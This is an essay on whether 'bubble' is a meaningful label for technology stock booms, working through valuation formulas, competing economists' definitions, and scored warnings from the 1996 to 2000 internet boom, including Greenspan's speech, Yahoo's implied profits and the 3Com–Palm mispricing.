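# Is "bubble" a useful word for the AI stock boom? How technology booms were judged while they happened, 1996 to 2026

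## What a share price contains and what the word "bubble" claims

In ordinary speech, a stock market bubble is a large rise in share prices that the speaker expects to end badly. Investors, economists and journalists used the word for internet companies in the late 1990s, for social networks from about 2011 to 2015, and since 2023 for companies that sell or depend on artificial intelligence (AI). Internet shares collapsed after March 2000, but Facebook, the largest social network, grew into one of the most valuable companies in the world. By 4 December 2026, AI shares had been falling for two months, but that does not show which earlier case they resemble.

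People often meant different things by "bubble" in these episodes. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, call the term "conceptually unstable". In market commentary it can mean only that prices have risen fast, whereas economists usually mean that expected profits don't justify part of the price. The economists' definition assumes there is a way to work out what a share should cost.

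### Shares, indexes and price ratios

A share is part ownership of a company. It entitles the holder to a proportional part of whatever the company pays out, usually as a regular cash payment called a dividend. A company's market value is its share price times its number of shares, so a company with one billion shares at $50 each has a market value of $50 billion. A stock index tracks the combined price of a list of shares. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large American companies and weights each by market value, so a few very large firms can move the whole index.

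A share price of $50 means little without some idea of what the company earns. The usual measure is the price-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by yearly profit per share. At $50, with a profit of $2 per share, the ratio is 25. One bad year can distort it. Suppose another company earned $2 per share for nine years and 50 cents in the tenth, and its shares cost $30. Its ratio is 60, more than twice the first company's, only because its profit fell that year.

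The economist Robert Shiller's version of the ratio, often called CAPE, deals with this by dividing the price by average profit over ten years, after adjusting for inflation. Ignoring inflation, the company with the bad year has a CAPE of about 16. In December 2025, the American market's CAPE was close to its dot-com peak, according to EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025). It has also been high for a long time. Crossing Wall Street's *Irrational Exuberance 20 Years On*, a blog post by an investor, criticizes the ratio for having shown the market as overpriced for almost all of the preceding 25 years.

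### Why honest investors reach different prices

Profit matters to a shareholder because it eventually becomes cash. The fundamental value of a share is the cash it is expected to pay its owners, discounted for time and risk. Discounting works like interest in reverse. An investor who requires a return of 8% a year will pay $1 today for an expected $1.08 next year.

The simplest formula for fundamental value assumes that dividends grow at one constant rate forever. DeRosa (2021), in *Bursting the Bubble*, a book-length case against the concept, uses it throughout, and credits it to a 1959 paper by Gordon. Let D be next year's dividend, g its yearly growth and r the required return. The price P is then the sum of all future dividends, each discounted by the number of years until it arrives:

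P = D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the one before it times (1 + g)/(1 + r). Multiply the whole series by that fraction, subtract the result from the original, and everything cancels except the opening term. That leaves P × (r − g)/(1 + r) = D/(1 + r), or more simply:

P = D / (r − g)

The formula works only if r is larger than g, because otherwise the sum grows without limit. Suppose three investors agree that a share will pay a $1 dividend next year and has a required return of 8%, but disagree about how fast the dividend will grow.

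| Expected growth | Fair price | Dividend expected in year 10 | Part of the price that comes from dividends after year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $25 | $1.42 | 69% |
| 5% | $33 | $1.55 | 75% |
| 6% | $50 | $1.69 | 83% |

The most optimistic of the three will pay twice as much as the least optimistic because their forecasts of annual dividend growth differ by two percentage points. It will take years to find out who is right. The most optimistic investor expects a dividend of $1.06 in the second year and the least optimistic expects $1.04, and even in the tenth year their forecasts differ by only 27 cents. Most of the share's value comes from dividends further in the future, which neither can yet observe.

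The required return affects the fair price just as strongly. If growth stays at 5% and the required return falls from 8% to 7%, the fair price rises from $33 to $50, even if nobody's view of the company has changed.

A price can therefore halve without anyone having been foolish. If investors who expected 6% growth come to expect 4%, the share price falls from $50 to $25. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) defines a crash as a drawdown (the fall from the highest price to a later low) of at least 40% within two years, so this fall would count as a crash if it happened in that time.

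The American crash of October 1987 is a hard test of this reasoning. In a conversation that Chicago Booth Review filmed in June 2016, the interviewer quoted the behavioural economist Richard Thaler as saying that prices fell by more than 25% between a Thursday and the following Monday, with no news to account for it. The economist Eugene Fama replied that people were then talking about a possible recession, which did not come. In the formula, a fall from $50 to $37.50 requires expected growth to drop only from 6% to about 5.3%. The small size of that change supports Fama's explanation, but the formula applies the lower growth rate forever, and it is difficult to see what investors could have learned about permanent growth over a weekend.

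Companies in a technology boom rarely grow at a constant rate, and many pay no dividend. Analysts instead forecast the cash left over after costs and investment for some years ahead, then add a lump sum for all later years, which they often calculate by dividing by the same r − g. Wang and Chen point out that forecasts for AI data centres have to allow for ageing equipment, electricity, cooling and dependence on a few customers. Even with this extra detail, the valuation remains sensitive to r − g, mostly through the lump sum.

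### The efficient-market hypothesis

Although careful people disagree this much about fair prices, Fama's efficient-market hypothesis gives a reason to trust the market price. It holds that prices already reflect available information, so public facts cannot help anyone beat the market reliably. As Cochrane and Moskowitz explain in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, when a signal appears that an asset will be worth more later, competing traders try to buy it today and push the price up until the signal is no longer useful. Price changes should then be unpredictable. This is a problem for warnings based on public facts, such as a high price-earnings ratio, because every seller could already see those facts.

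Thaler told Chicago Booth Review that the efficient-market hypothesis contains two separate claims, that investors cannot beat the market and that prices are right. He and Fama nearly agree that ordinary investors should behave as if they cannot beat the market. They disagree about whether prices are right. A market could well be hard to beat even if its prices are badly wrong.

Economists call the difficulty in testing whether prices are right the joint-hypothesis problem. Suppose a researcher assumes a required return of 8%, expects 5% growth, and finds the $1-dividend share selling at $50. The researcher could conclude that the share costs about $17 too much, or that investors required a return of only 7%. The data fit both conclusions. Fama favors the second kind of explanation, and says that people's willingness to bear risk changes dramatically over time, falling in bad periods and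 recovering in good ones.

The fund managers Cliff Asness and John Liew, who both took their doctorates under Fama, accept the logic but limit it. In Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency*, they argue that only a *reasonable* account of how investors set prices should count as a defence. They think the required return would have had to be implausibly low to justify prices in early 2000. They admit that deciding what is "reasonable" takes judgement. That seems acceptable, because if any required return could be used to defend the hypothesis, no price could ever contradict it.

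### Four meanings of "bubble"

In economics, "bubble" usually means **a price above fundamental value**. In principle, this definition can be applied before a fall, because it refers only to today's price and expectations. The difficulty is specifying the fundamental price, which *Asset price bubbles under model uncertainty and short-sale constraints* (2025) says must be done before a bubble can be analysed rigorously. When Thaler defined bubbles for Chicago Booth Review as prices above a rational valuation, Fama asked, "what's the test of that?"

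Thaler offered one good test, a closed-end fund with the ticker symbol CUBA. A closed-end fund is an investment fund whose own shares trade on an exchange, so their price can be compared with the market value of what the fund holds. This one held nothing in Cuba and legally could not. For years it sold for 10 to 15% less than its holdings were worth. When President Obama announced that he intended to relax relations with Cuba, it jumped to a 70% premium. Investors were paying about $170 for $100 worth of cruise lines and Mexican companies, and anyone could have checked this that day. Fama called it an anecdote. He is right that the example is tiny, but it shows that a price can be visibly wrong before it falls. It does not help much with AI companies, because their profits in 2040 have no quoted price to compare with.

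Asness proposes getting around the missing benchmark by defining a bubble as "a price that no reasonable future outcome can justify" (quoted in Alpha Architect, 2013). The constant-growth formula can be used to apply this test by working out the growth that a price implies. A share at $100 with a $1 dividend and an 8% required return implies dividend growth of 7% a year forever. If the economy grows at 5%, the company must eventually become larger than the economy, which no reasonable person can believe. Asness thought technology shares in early 2000 failed the test in this way, because their prices could be justified only if their owners eventually received the GDP of the Earth.

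The investment firm Research Affiliates uses a looser definition. In Advisor Perspectives' *Yes. It's a Bubble. So What?* (2018), it calls an asset a bubble if reasonable cash-flow forecasts offer little chance of beating bonds or cash, and buyers are counting on somebody else to pay more later. A later article by the firm adds that the growth needed to justify the price only has to be implausible, not impossible. This definition covers more cases, but it will also wrongly label more of them as bubbles, because implausible forecasts occasionally come true, and in technology the exceptions tend to be enormous.

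A buyer who counts on resale is not necessarily irrational, so evidence of speculation is weaker evidence of error than it seems. In economists' model of "rational bubbles", which Wang and Chen describe, the price is fundamental value plus an extra component that people pay only because they expect to resell. Investors will hold the asset only if this component grows on average at the return they require. If they require 8% and there is no chance of collapse, $10 of it must become $10.80 after a year. If it has a one-in-five chance of vanishing each year, it must grow by 35% in the years when it survives. A buyer who knows all this could still rationally buy.

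In his Nobel lecture, *Speculative Asset Prices*, Shiller (2014) describes a bubble as a social epidemic. News of rising prices excites investors, and the excitement spreads by "psychological contagion", along with stories that might justify the price. An observer could look for this in surveys or press coverage while prices are rising. Shiller does not think a bubble has to burst suddenly, and he would prefer a metaphor that doesn't imply it. The weakness of the definition is that enthusiasm can also spread about something that deserves it, and contagion alone does not measure how far the price is wrong.

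*Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (Fama, 2013) defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Under this definition, if nobody could have predicted the fall, there was no bubble, however far prices eventually dropped. Fama thinks nobody has shown that they can predict such falls. Alpha Architect's *Are Stock Market Bubbles Identifiable?* quotes his conclusion that confident statements about bubbles rest "on beliefs, not reliable evidence".

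Of all the definitions, this one is the most clearly about real-time use, and it is also the most demanding. "Predictable" could mean that the average return after a large run-up (a big price rise over a stated period, justified or not) is poor, or only that a crash has become more likely. Greenwood and colleagues found that, historically, large run-ups made a crash more likely but were not followed by poor returns on average.

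**A boom and then a crash.** Financial historians often define a bubble by the price pattern alone. The economist William Goetzmann, whose study DeRosa summarises, defined a boom as a national market doubling within one year or within three, and a bubble as a boom after which the market halved, either in the next year or over the next five. Anyone who applies this test to a price chart will get the same answer, but it can't identify a bubble until the market has fallen. Scott Sumner, an economist who rejects most uses of the word "bubble", makes this complaint in the comments on Econlib's *Two Definitions of Bubbles* (2024).

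Choosing episodes by their peaks can also make random price moves look like a bubble. The economist Stephen Ross simulated ten-year runs of daily share prices in which every move was random. He found the highest price in each run and examined the 100 days on either side of it. These stretches showed statistically significant patterns, even though the simulation had built none into the prices. On average, prices rose faster and faster towards the peak and then drifted down, the shape people associate with a bubble. A chart with that shape is therefore weak evidence of a bubble if someone chose it afterwards because of its peak.

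It is also unclear how long to wait before judging whether a price rise was a bubble. Thaler showed Fama a graph of American house prices that rose steeply from about 2000 and fell back after the financial crisis. Fama objected that the graph ended too soon, because prices had since returned to their peak, and asked which of the movements was the bubble.

"Bubble" can also mean **a wave of investment that loses money**. The excess is then in building, not necessarily in share prices. EconoFact cites the American railroads of the nineteenth century, which borrowed heavily to lay more track than the country needed at the time. When investors would not buy all the bonds they offered, many railroads went bankrupt, and the panic of 1873 followed. The track remained, and railways were still useful.

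An observer can measure the spending and compare it with revenue before any bust, but whether it will lose money remains a forecast until it is clear whether the customers have turned up. This kind of loss often comes with a fall in share prices, but the two need not hit the same people. AI could produce large gains for the businesses that use it while competition leaves the firms that built the data centres with poor returns. Shareholders in the two groups would then disagree about whether there had been a bubble.

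Commentators easily shift between these meanings. Brookings' *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025) never defines "bubble", says that experts can rarely forecast bubbles before they burst, and then recommends watching six things: investment levels, data centre construction times, adoption, product prices, competition and public trust. These are sensible indicators of whether the spending will pay off, but none of them measures share prices, even though the essay starts from the fact that share prices are high.

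For judging warnings, "bubble" in the strict sense has to mean a price above fundamental value that people can recognise as such before it falls. The CUBA fund meets this definition, but a boom doesn't necessarily meet it just because it ended in a crash.

### What would make the word useful

Even with a clear definition, "bubble" is useful only if it meets three requirements. Observers must be able to recognise a bubble while it is happening, which rules out defining one as a boom followed by a crash. The word must also add something to "expensive" or "risky", and using it must improve some decision.

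A share can be expensive without being in a bubble. Suppose an investor pays $50 for the $1-dividend share and growth turns out to be 4%, not 6%. If later buyers keep paying the same multiple of dividends, the investor earns 2% in dividends plus 4% in growth, or 6% a year. That is less than the required 8%, but it is still a gain and may well beat a savings account. "Risky" means that the range of possible outcomes is wide, and it includes very good ones. Someone who says "bubble" has to mean more than "expensive" or "risky", at least that buyers at this price should expect to do worse than they would in bonds or cash.

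Asness and Liew did not think American shares were in a bubble in 1996, and they say they would not change that view with hindsight, because expected returns were lower than average but the market was perhaps still rational. They thought the word "bubble" applied only near the peak in early 2000.

Asness and Liew's own business shows why the requirement about decisions is separate. In August 1998, shortly before expensive shares soared, they launched a fund that bought cheap shares and bet against expensive ones. Clients agreed that prices looked crazy but said they would have to fire the firm anyway if this went on. Asness and Liew doubt that their firm could have survived losses for much longer than it did. They add that someone acting on Shiller's view from 1996 would probably have lost money, because few investors could have held on long enough to profit. A correct diagnosis may help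 a saver who is deciding how much to hold in shares for 20 years, but harm a fund manager whose clients review the results every quarter.

### How to score a warning

After a crash, attention goes to whoever predicted it. Fama complains in WNIN's *What's a Bubble?* (2013) that the media find such a person and anoint them, without going back over past predictions to see whether the success was luck. Shiller was the person in question, and Fama said that ten correct calls in a row would convince him. Shiller thought he could probably manage it if he lived long enough. Ten bubbles is more than most careers contain, so a fair comparison has to get more information out of each warning than a simple hit or miss. The following entries do that, and they apply equally to a market, a sector or a single company:

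- **The warning level and the lead time.** The warning level is the price of the share or index on the day the warning appeared. The lead time runs from that day to the price peak that followed.
- **The further rise.** This is the percentage gain from the warning level to the peak, and it is what a reader who sold at once gave up.
- **A lasting fall below the warning level.** The price must later have dropped below the warning level and stayed there for a year.
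- **The return against the market after five and ten years,** with dividends included. For a warning about the market as a whole, the nearest equivalent comparison is with cash or bonds.

Suppose an index stands at 100 when a commentator calls it a bubble. It climbs to 220 over three years and then loses 60%, which takes it to 88. A reader who sold at the warning missed a gain of 120% and, at the very bottom, had avoided a loss of only 12%, before counting missed dividends. The newspapers will still report a spectacular crash and say the commentator was right. If the index is back above 100 four months later, the fall does not count as lasting. A lasting fall must continue for a full year because few people buy back on the worst day, and only those who do would benefit from a dip of a few weeks.

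The most famous warning of the 1990s does poorly by this measure. On 5 December 1996 Alan Greenspan, who chaired the American central bank, raised the possibility of "irrational exuberance" in asset prices, though only as a question and without giving a date. Fama's figures, which DeRosa reports, start two days earlier. They show that the market had more than doubled by 1 September 2000, about three years and nine months after the warning, and was still 15% above its starting level at its low in March 2003.

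The last term, a false alarm, is a warning not followed by the predicted fall within the period its author stated or clearly implied. Warnings often lack dates, which makes this term hard to apply. "Prices will halve within two years" can be a false alarm, but "This will end in tears" almost never can, because it sets no deadline. The entries for the further rise and for the five- and ten-year returns still apply to an undated warning, since a reader who acted on it had to sell on a particular day.

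## Warnings and defences while internet shares rose, 1996 to March 2000

On 3 December 1996, two days before Alan Greenspan asked his question about "irrational exuberance", nine outside economists and market analysts privately briefed him and his colleagues at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. *A Short Note on the Size of the Dot-Com Bubble* (DeLong and Magin, 2006) quotes a Wall Street Journal account of the meeting, at which both sides of the argument over high share prices were heard. Abby Joseph Cohen of the investment bank Goldman Sachs listed changes in the economy that she thought justified the prices. Robert Shiller and the Harvard economist John Campbell handed out ten pages of charts reaching back to 1872, and warned that share prices would at best stay flat. They did not directly answer Cohen's points, even though their forecast assumed that the economy had not changed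 much.

### The charts and the speech

*Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook* (Campbell and Shiller, 2001) explains the reasoning behind the charts. Since 1872, yearly dividends had averaged 4.65% of share prices. When prices are high relative to dividends, this percentage is low, and it can return to its average only if dividends grow unusually fast or prices do badly. If prices are unpredictable, the adjustment must come from dividends. Campbell and Shiller tested this by measuring how dividends and prices changed from each year until the percentage next crossed its average. The starting percentage explained 0.25% of the variation in dividend growth and 63% of the variation in price growth, so historically the adjustment had come from prices.

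But the wait ranged from one to twenty years. The dividend percentage explained less than 1% of the variation in price changes over one year and 9% over ten years. CAPE (price divided by ten-year average profit) explained 30% over ten years.

In late 1996 CAPE was above 25, higher than at any time since 1929, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *They called him "Mr. Bubble"*. Shiller had already concluded in July, in a passage that CFA Institute quotes, that the market was "quite likely to decline substantially in value" over ten years and that long-run investors should stay out. He also asked readers to treat this with great caution, since the economy might have changed in ways that made the past a poor guide.

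Greenspan's speech *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (1996) is milder than its reputation. He mentioned share prices while discussing which prices a central bank should care about. He first gave a reason for them to be high, that low inflation reduces uncertainty and so investors accept lower returns. Then he asked, "how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values", and mentioned Japan's long decline. He added that central bankers need not worry about a collapsing bubble unless it threatens the wider economy, and that the crash of 1987 had done little damage. Lichtenberg (2026) points out that nobody was yet talking about a "dot-com bubble".

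Greenspan had been blunter in private. In September 1996 he told colleagues that there was a stock market bubble problem, and that raising margin requirements would certainly get rid of it. These requirements limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. In January 2000 he told the Senate that, according to all the studies, margin requirements had nothing to do with the level of share prices. The Nation's *Il Maestro's Failed Magic* calls this duplicity. A kinder reading is that he had changed his mind. Either way, the Fed did not raise margin requirements during the boom.

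Investors took the speech as a hint about interest rates. Shares fell by about 3% in Tokyo and Hong Kong and opened 4% lower in London and Frankfurt. American shares recovered most of their early losses, and the S&P 500 closed down 0.64% (Elfenbein, 2014, *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18*).

Wayne Angell, a former Fed governor who was by then chief economist at the investment bank Bear Stearns, partly defended stock prices the next day. In the Los Angeles Times' *Greenspan's Longer View* (1996), he says that investors had a lot to be exuberant about, above all the coming of the information age. But he says they could count that change only once, and that it could not justify 12,000 on the Dow Jones industrial average. The Dow, an index of 30 large American companies, then stood above 6,400. It peaked at 11,723 in January 2000.

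### Scoring the December 1996 warning

Greenspan did not say which shares he meant, so the score depends on which index is used. Unlike the S&P 500, the Nasdaq composite covers only shares on the Nasdaq exchange, where most young technology companies were listed.

| | S&P 500 | Nasdaq composite |
|---|---|---|
| Warning level, 5 December 1996 | 744 | 1,300 |
| Peak | 1,527 (24 March 2000) | 5,049 (10 March 2000) |
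| Further rise | 105% | 288% |
| Low of October 2002 | 777 (4% above warning level) | 1,114 (14% below) |
| Low of March 2009 | 677 (9% below) | 1,269 (2% below) |
| Lasting fall below warning level | No | No |
| After five years, without dividends | 1,170 (up 57%) | 2,047 (up 57%) |
| After ten years, without dividends | 1,415 (up 90%) | 2,452 (up 89%) |

The speech came about three years and three months before both indexes peaked. Greenspan later told Fortune (2025) that anyone who left the market at his speech "would have missed another 80%", which the magazine corrects to nearly 100%. Elfenbein puts the gain at 114%, counting dividends and almost every American share. A reader who took the speech as a warning about technology shares missed a far larger gain.

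That reader also did better at the bottom. The S&P 500 never closed below its warning level in the dot-com crash. Its low of 776.76, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Market Highlights (and Lows) in 2002*, was slightly above that level. The Nasdaq did fall below its own warning level, but the Los Angeles Times' *Bull Market Made Final Charge Three Years Ago* (2003) reports that it was back at 1,446 by January 2003, far too soon for the fall to count as lasting.

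The S&P 500 did not fall back to its level at the time of Greenspan's speech, about 744, until a different crisis, the banking crash of 2008. On 27 February 2009 it closed at about 735, which Calculated Risk (2009), in *Party Like It's ... 1996*, noted was below the level at the speech. By the middle of March it was above 744 again. R Street's *Alan Greenspan's 'irrational exuberance,' then and now* calculates that the Nasdaq in February 2009 was 21% below its level at the speech after adjusting for inflation.

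The two indexes had almost identical gains after five years and after ten, although one had risen nearly three times as far as the other in between. Cash earned roughly 27% over the five years and 42% over the ten, well below the gains on shares even before dividends. An investor who sold everything after hearing Greenspan would therefore have done better holding either index, unless he bought back close to one of the lows.

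Unlike Greenspan's question, which had no date, Shiller's forecast covered ten years and so could prove to be a false alarm. He expected shares to lose real value and to return about nothing even with dividends. The economist J. Bradford DeLong, whom Shiller had convinced at the time, checked the result in Project Syndicate and found a real return of about 6% a year. He gives three reasons, each explaining about a third of the difference: faster productivity growth from technology, a shift of income from wages to profits, and investors' greater willingness to bear risk. The first two are changes in the economy of the kind Cohen had been arguing for. None of the three was obvious in 1996, and DeLong still thinks betting on Shiller's forecast was reasonable, though very risky.

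Campbell and Shiller's method did better with the prices of January 2000, when CAPE had reached 44.9, against a previous record of 28.0 in 1929. One version of the same calculations implied that share prices would fall about 45% after inflation over ten years. (They print 55%, but their own regression figure of −0.6 in logarithms works out at 45%.) The S&P 500 lost almost 40% after inflation between January 2000 and January 2010. Campbell and Shiller published the calculation in 2001, after the fall had begun, so it hardly counts as a warning. It does suggest that the ratio had some predictive value, and that in 1996 it was not extreme enough to outweigh good news about profits.

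DeLong and Magin go further and argue that there was no bubble in 1996. They calculate what a buyer at each date had earned by October 2005, after inflation, and call the Nasdaq overpriced only if this return falls short of a yardstick. The bubble starts in April 1997 if the yardstick is 6.5% a year, the usual return on shares, and in October 1998 if it is 3%, the return on bonds. The test is sensible, although nobody could have applied it at the time, but their figures look wrong. They put the Nasdaq in December 1996 at 42% of its autumn 2005 level, but the index rose from 1,300 to about 2,100 between those dates, which makes the correct figure about 60%. With the right starting level, the real return from the date of the speech drops from their 8.1% a year to between 3% and 4%, so technology shares in 1996 fall short of the 6.5% yardstick. The S&P 500, at a little under 5%, also falls short,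 though by less.

### The case for higher prices

The optimists also made dated forecasts, and for three years theirs were much better. Around the middle of 1997, when the Nasdaq had just passed 1,500, the strategist Laszlo Birinyi predicted that it would reach 2,800 by the end of 1999. Economic Historian's *The Narrative Life of a Bubble* reports that few people believed him. He was right, and the index closed 1999 above 4,000. Somebody who bought on his forecast and never sold was down by a quarter in October 2002, though his forecast extended only to the end of 1999.

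The journalist James Glassman and the economist Kevin Hassett made a more ambitious argument in their book *Dow 36,000*, published in autumn 1999, when the Dow was a little above 10,000. They said that shares had been no riskier than government bonds over long periods, so investors had no good reason to demand a higher return from shares. As investors came to understand this, they would bid up share prices until the extra return disappeared.

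The constant-growth formula shows why the number came out so large. A share with a $1 dividend that grows at 5% a year is worth $33 at a required return of 8% and $100 at 6%, with no increase in company earnings. The weak step is the claim about risk. Good returns over every thirty-year period don't help an investor who may need the money in five years, and many people who intend to hold for thirty years sell after a bad year. Glassman and Hassett thought the adjustment might take only three to five years, but the Dow did not close above 36,000 until November 2021.

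Bank analysts were mostly on the same side. Cohen remained optimistic throughout the run-up, and for most of it she gave her clients much better advice than Shiller would have. Analysts who covered internet companies had another reason to be optimistic, because their employers earned fees for taking those companies public. This conflict of interest is a good reason to give their price targets little weight, but it does not show that the prices were wrong.

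The most careful defence came from Eduardo Schwartz, a finance professor, and Mark Moon, who worked at an investment firm. They valued an internet company roughly as a trader values an option. In their model, revenue growth starts high, moves randomly and gradually settles towards a normal rate, and the company goes bankrupt if it runs out of cash. A computer simulates thousands of possible futures and averages the company's value across them.

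Uncertainty about growth raises expected revenue in this kind of model. If a company's revenue is certain to grow by 20% a year, it will be 6.2 times as large after ten years. If growth is equally likely to be 0% or 40% a year, revenue will either stay the same or become 28.9 times as large, for an average of 15 times. Expected revenue is more than twice as high as in the first case, though the average growth rate is still 20%. The possibility of bankruptcy also raises the estimated value of the shares, because shareholders can lose no more than they put in.

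Schwartz and Moon concluded that very high prices could be rational if initial growth was high enough and uncertain enough. They also found that small changes in the assumptions changed the result a great deal. A critic who tried only one growth rate therefore had not shown that a price was impossible. The model also gave investors little reason to pay any particular price, because it could produce almost any price.

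### Warnings in 1998 and 1999

In April 1998 The Economist put "America's bubble economy" on its cover and urged the Fed to raise interest rates. The S&P 500 was at about 1,120 and rose another 36% before it peaked. The warning still did much better than Greenspan's, because the index later spent well over a year below 1,120 and was about a fifth lower five years after the article. In January 1999 the magazine explained why internet shares would fall.

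Greenspan gave another warning the same month, telling Congress that recent profits made it doubtful whether share prices could keep up their performance. Benzinga reports that the Nasdaq rose that day to a record close of 2,415. It more than doubled again over the next fourteen months.

Warren Buffett, who runs the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, argued in Fortune in November 1999 that the internet would change the world, but that this had little to do with whether its investors would get rich. Cars had changed the world too, yet only three of the roughly 2,000 American companies that had made them were left. By his count, airlines had made no money in total for their owners between the first flight and 1992. He argued that shareholders' returns depended on whether a particular company could protect its profits from competitors.

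An admirer of the technology can fully agree with this warning about the sector. But it does not specify what price is too high, and it allows for a few enormous winners. Buffett was more definite about the market as a whole. He expected American shares to return about 6% a year over the following 17 years, though he declined to say when prices would fall. Many investors were counting on more than twice that return. The actual return was somewhat less than 5% a year.

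Anthony and Michael Perkins, the brothers behind the technology magazine Red Herring, published *The Internet Bubble* that autumn and told readers to sell. They calculated that the companies' revenues would have to grow by around 80% a year for five years to justify their market values. This method is more useful than most talk of bubbles because readers who disagree can change an assumption and recalculate the growth required.

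### What Yahoo's price required

Yahoo, which ran the most popular website of the time, sold for 2,240 times yearly profit at its peak in early 2000, according to *Yes, the AI Stock Bubble Is a Bubble*, an essay by the economist Gary Smith in Mind Matters. The company's market value was about $125 billion, which implies a yearly profit of about $56 million.

Suppose a buyer wants a return of 10% a year, gets no dividends for ten years, and then sells at a price-earnings ratio of 30, which is generous for a mature company. The share price must rise to 1.1¹⁰, or 2.59, times what the buyer paid. If profit did not change, the ratio would then be about 5,800. For the ratio to be 30, profit must grow to 194 times its starting level. The table repeats the calculation with more and less generous assumptions.

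| Required return | Price-earnings ratio after ten years | Profit growth needed each year | Profit needed in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 50 | 58% | $5.4 billion |
| 10% | 30 | 69% | $10.8 billion |
| 10% | 20 | 76% | $16.2 billion |

For comparison, Walmart was then earning about $5.4 billion a year and General Electric $10.7 billion. On the middle assumptions, an internet directory funded by advertising had to become as profitable as General Electric within a decade for its shareholders to earn an ordinary return.

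Smith's own version overstates the profits Yahoo needed to justify its price. He says the price made sense only if Yahoo matched Walmart's profit in 2001, earned twice that in 2002, three times that in 2003 and so on indefinitely. At a required return of 10%, those profits would be worth more than $550 billion, over four times what Yahoo cost. The profits it actually needed were lower, but still very hard to achieve.

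Schwartz and Moon's point applies here as well. The $10.8 billion is an average over possible futures, most of which could be failures. With a one-in-ten chance of success and no value otherwise, Yahoo would have to earn $108 billion if it succeeded, ten times as much as General Electric. Google's parent, which is in the same business, did earn about $100 billion in 2024, but that was 24 years later. "Impossible" is therefore a little too strong for Yahoo's price, but "implausible" seems about right, and an investor could have worked that out in January 2000 with simple arithmetic.

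### 3Com and Palm

All such calculations depend on a guess about the future, but one case in March 2000 required hardly any guessing. 3Com, a profitable maker of computer network equipment, owned Palm, which made popular hand-held computers. In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, Lamont and Thaler (2003) examine what happened when 3Com began to separate the two companies.

On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public at $38 a share. It kept the other 95% and announced that it would give those shares to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. An investor who wanted Palm shares could buy them directly, or buy 3Com and receive them later along with a stake in 3Com's other assets, which included more than $10 in cash and securities per 3Com share.

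On its first day of trading, Palm touched $165 and closed at $95.06. Each 3Com share carried a claim on 1.525 Palm shares, worth $145, so it should have cost at least that much. 3Com instead fell from $104.13 the day before to close at $81.81. Those prices implied a value of −$63 a share, or about −$22 billion in total, for the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with no debt. The Wall Street Journal and the New York Times both wrote about the mispricing the next day, but it lasted for more than two months.

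A trader should have been able to profit from this by short selling, which means borrowing a share, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. For each 3Com share, she would have sold 1.525 borrowed Palm shares for $145, paid $82 for the 3Com share, and kept $63. When 3Com distributed its Palm shares, she could have returned hers to the lender and still owned the rest of 3Com. But with only 5% of Palm on the market, very few shares were available to borrow, and those were expensive, so hardly anyone could profit even though the prices were badly wrong relative to each other. Lamont and Thaler conclude that this contradicts the efficient-market hypothesis's claim that "prices are right", but not its claim that there is "no free lunch".

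Palm was not an isolated case. They searched for every similar sale between 1996 and 2000 and found 18. In six of them, the parent company's share price clearly implied a negative value for its other assets, and all six involved technology companies. The buyers of the expensive shares were mostly individuals, who did not hold them for long. On an average day in the first weeks, 38% of the subsidiaries' tradable shares changed hands, against 7% for the parents. Buyers who planned to sell within days may not have cared that a cheaper version would arrive in six months.

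Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024) reply in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles* that traded Palm shares and those held by 3Com were different assets. The owner of a traded share could lend it to short sellers for a high fee, whereas 3Com could not legally lend its 95%. A traded share should therefore have cost more, by the value of the fees it could earn until the separation. In their example, a $100 share that earns $28 in fees over a year would be worth $72 without them. The separation was also uncertain, because 3Com's board could cancel it and it depended on a tax ruling. In 30% of 84 earlier cases where a parent company seemed to have negative value, prices never corrected as expected.

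Even if the rest of 3Com was worthless, 3Com's price implied at most $54 for each Palm share it held, 44% below Palm's traded price. Borrowing fees would have had to run at nearly 60% a year to explain that gap over the nine months to December. Cherkes and colleagues find fees that high at times, but in April and early May they were about 25%. They might have been higher in the first weeks, when Palm was hardest to borrow. If they were not, doubt about the separation must explain much of the gap.

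Cherkes and colleagues admit that their reply also leaves unexplained the people who paid $95 for a Palm share and collected no lending fees. There must have been some, because whenever someone borrows a share and sells it, a new buyer owns it, and not every owner can lend. Cherkes and colleagues suggest that these buyers doubted the separation would happen. Perhaps a few did, but it seems more likely that most wanted Palm and did not look at 3Com.

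"Bubble" fits Palm in the strict sense, because the price was too high and people said so in print before it fell. The word is harder to apply to the whole sector. DeLong and Magin list Palm first among the facts that make them certain the whole market was overvalued, but Palm's publicly traded shares were worth at most $2.5 billion, and the mispricing depended on their scarcity. Cisco shares were easy to borrow, and Lamont and Thaler report that internet shares in general cost only about one percentage point a year more to borrow than other shares.

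They still think the case counts against the sector, because Palm's price should have been the easiest for the market to get right. A trader who bet against Palm faced little risk and had a date by which the prices had to come into line. Yahoo had no such date, so a trader who bet against it could be right and still go bankrupt, and fund managers who tried it were losing clients. Only about 2% of American mutual funds sold shares short. These limits on short selling refute one common defence of internet prices, that professionals would have corrected any serious mistake, but they don't show that the prices were wrong. Showing that requires something like the Yahoo calculation.

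### The last warnings

The Nasdaq peaked on 10 March 2000. Four days later, a Wall Street Journal article by the economist Jeremy Siegel called large technology shares "a sucker bet". Several of the biggest, including Cisco, sold for more than 100 times profit, and Siegel could find no large company that had gone on to justify such a ratio. Under the assumptions in the middle row of the Yahoo table, a ratio of 100 requires profit to grow by 24% a year for ten years. Small companies occasionally grow that fast, but Siegel argued that companies already among the largest in the world do not.

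He was worth listening to because he was not habitually pessimistic. He was the best-known advocate of holding shares for the long run, and he had defended the "Nifty Fifty", the fashionable growth shares of the early 1970s. He calculated that someone who bought them at their peak had nearly matched the S&P 500 over the next 26 years.

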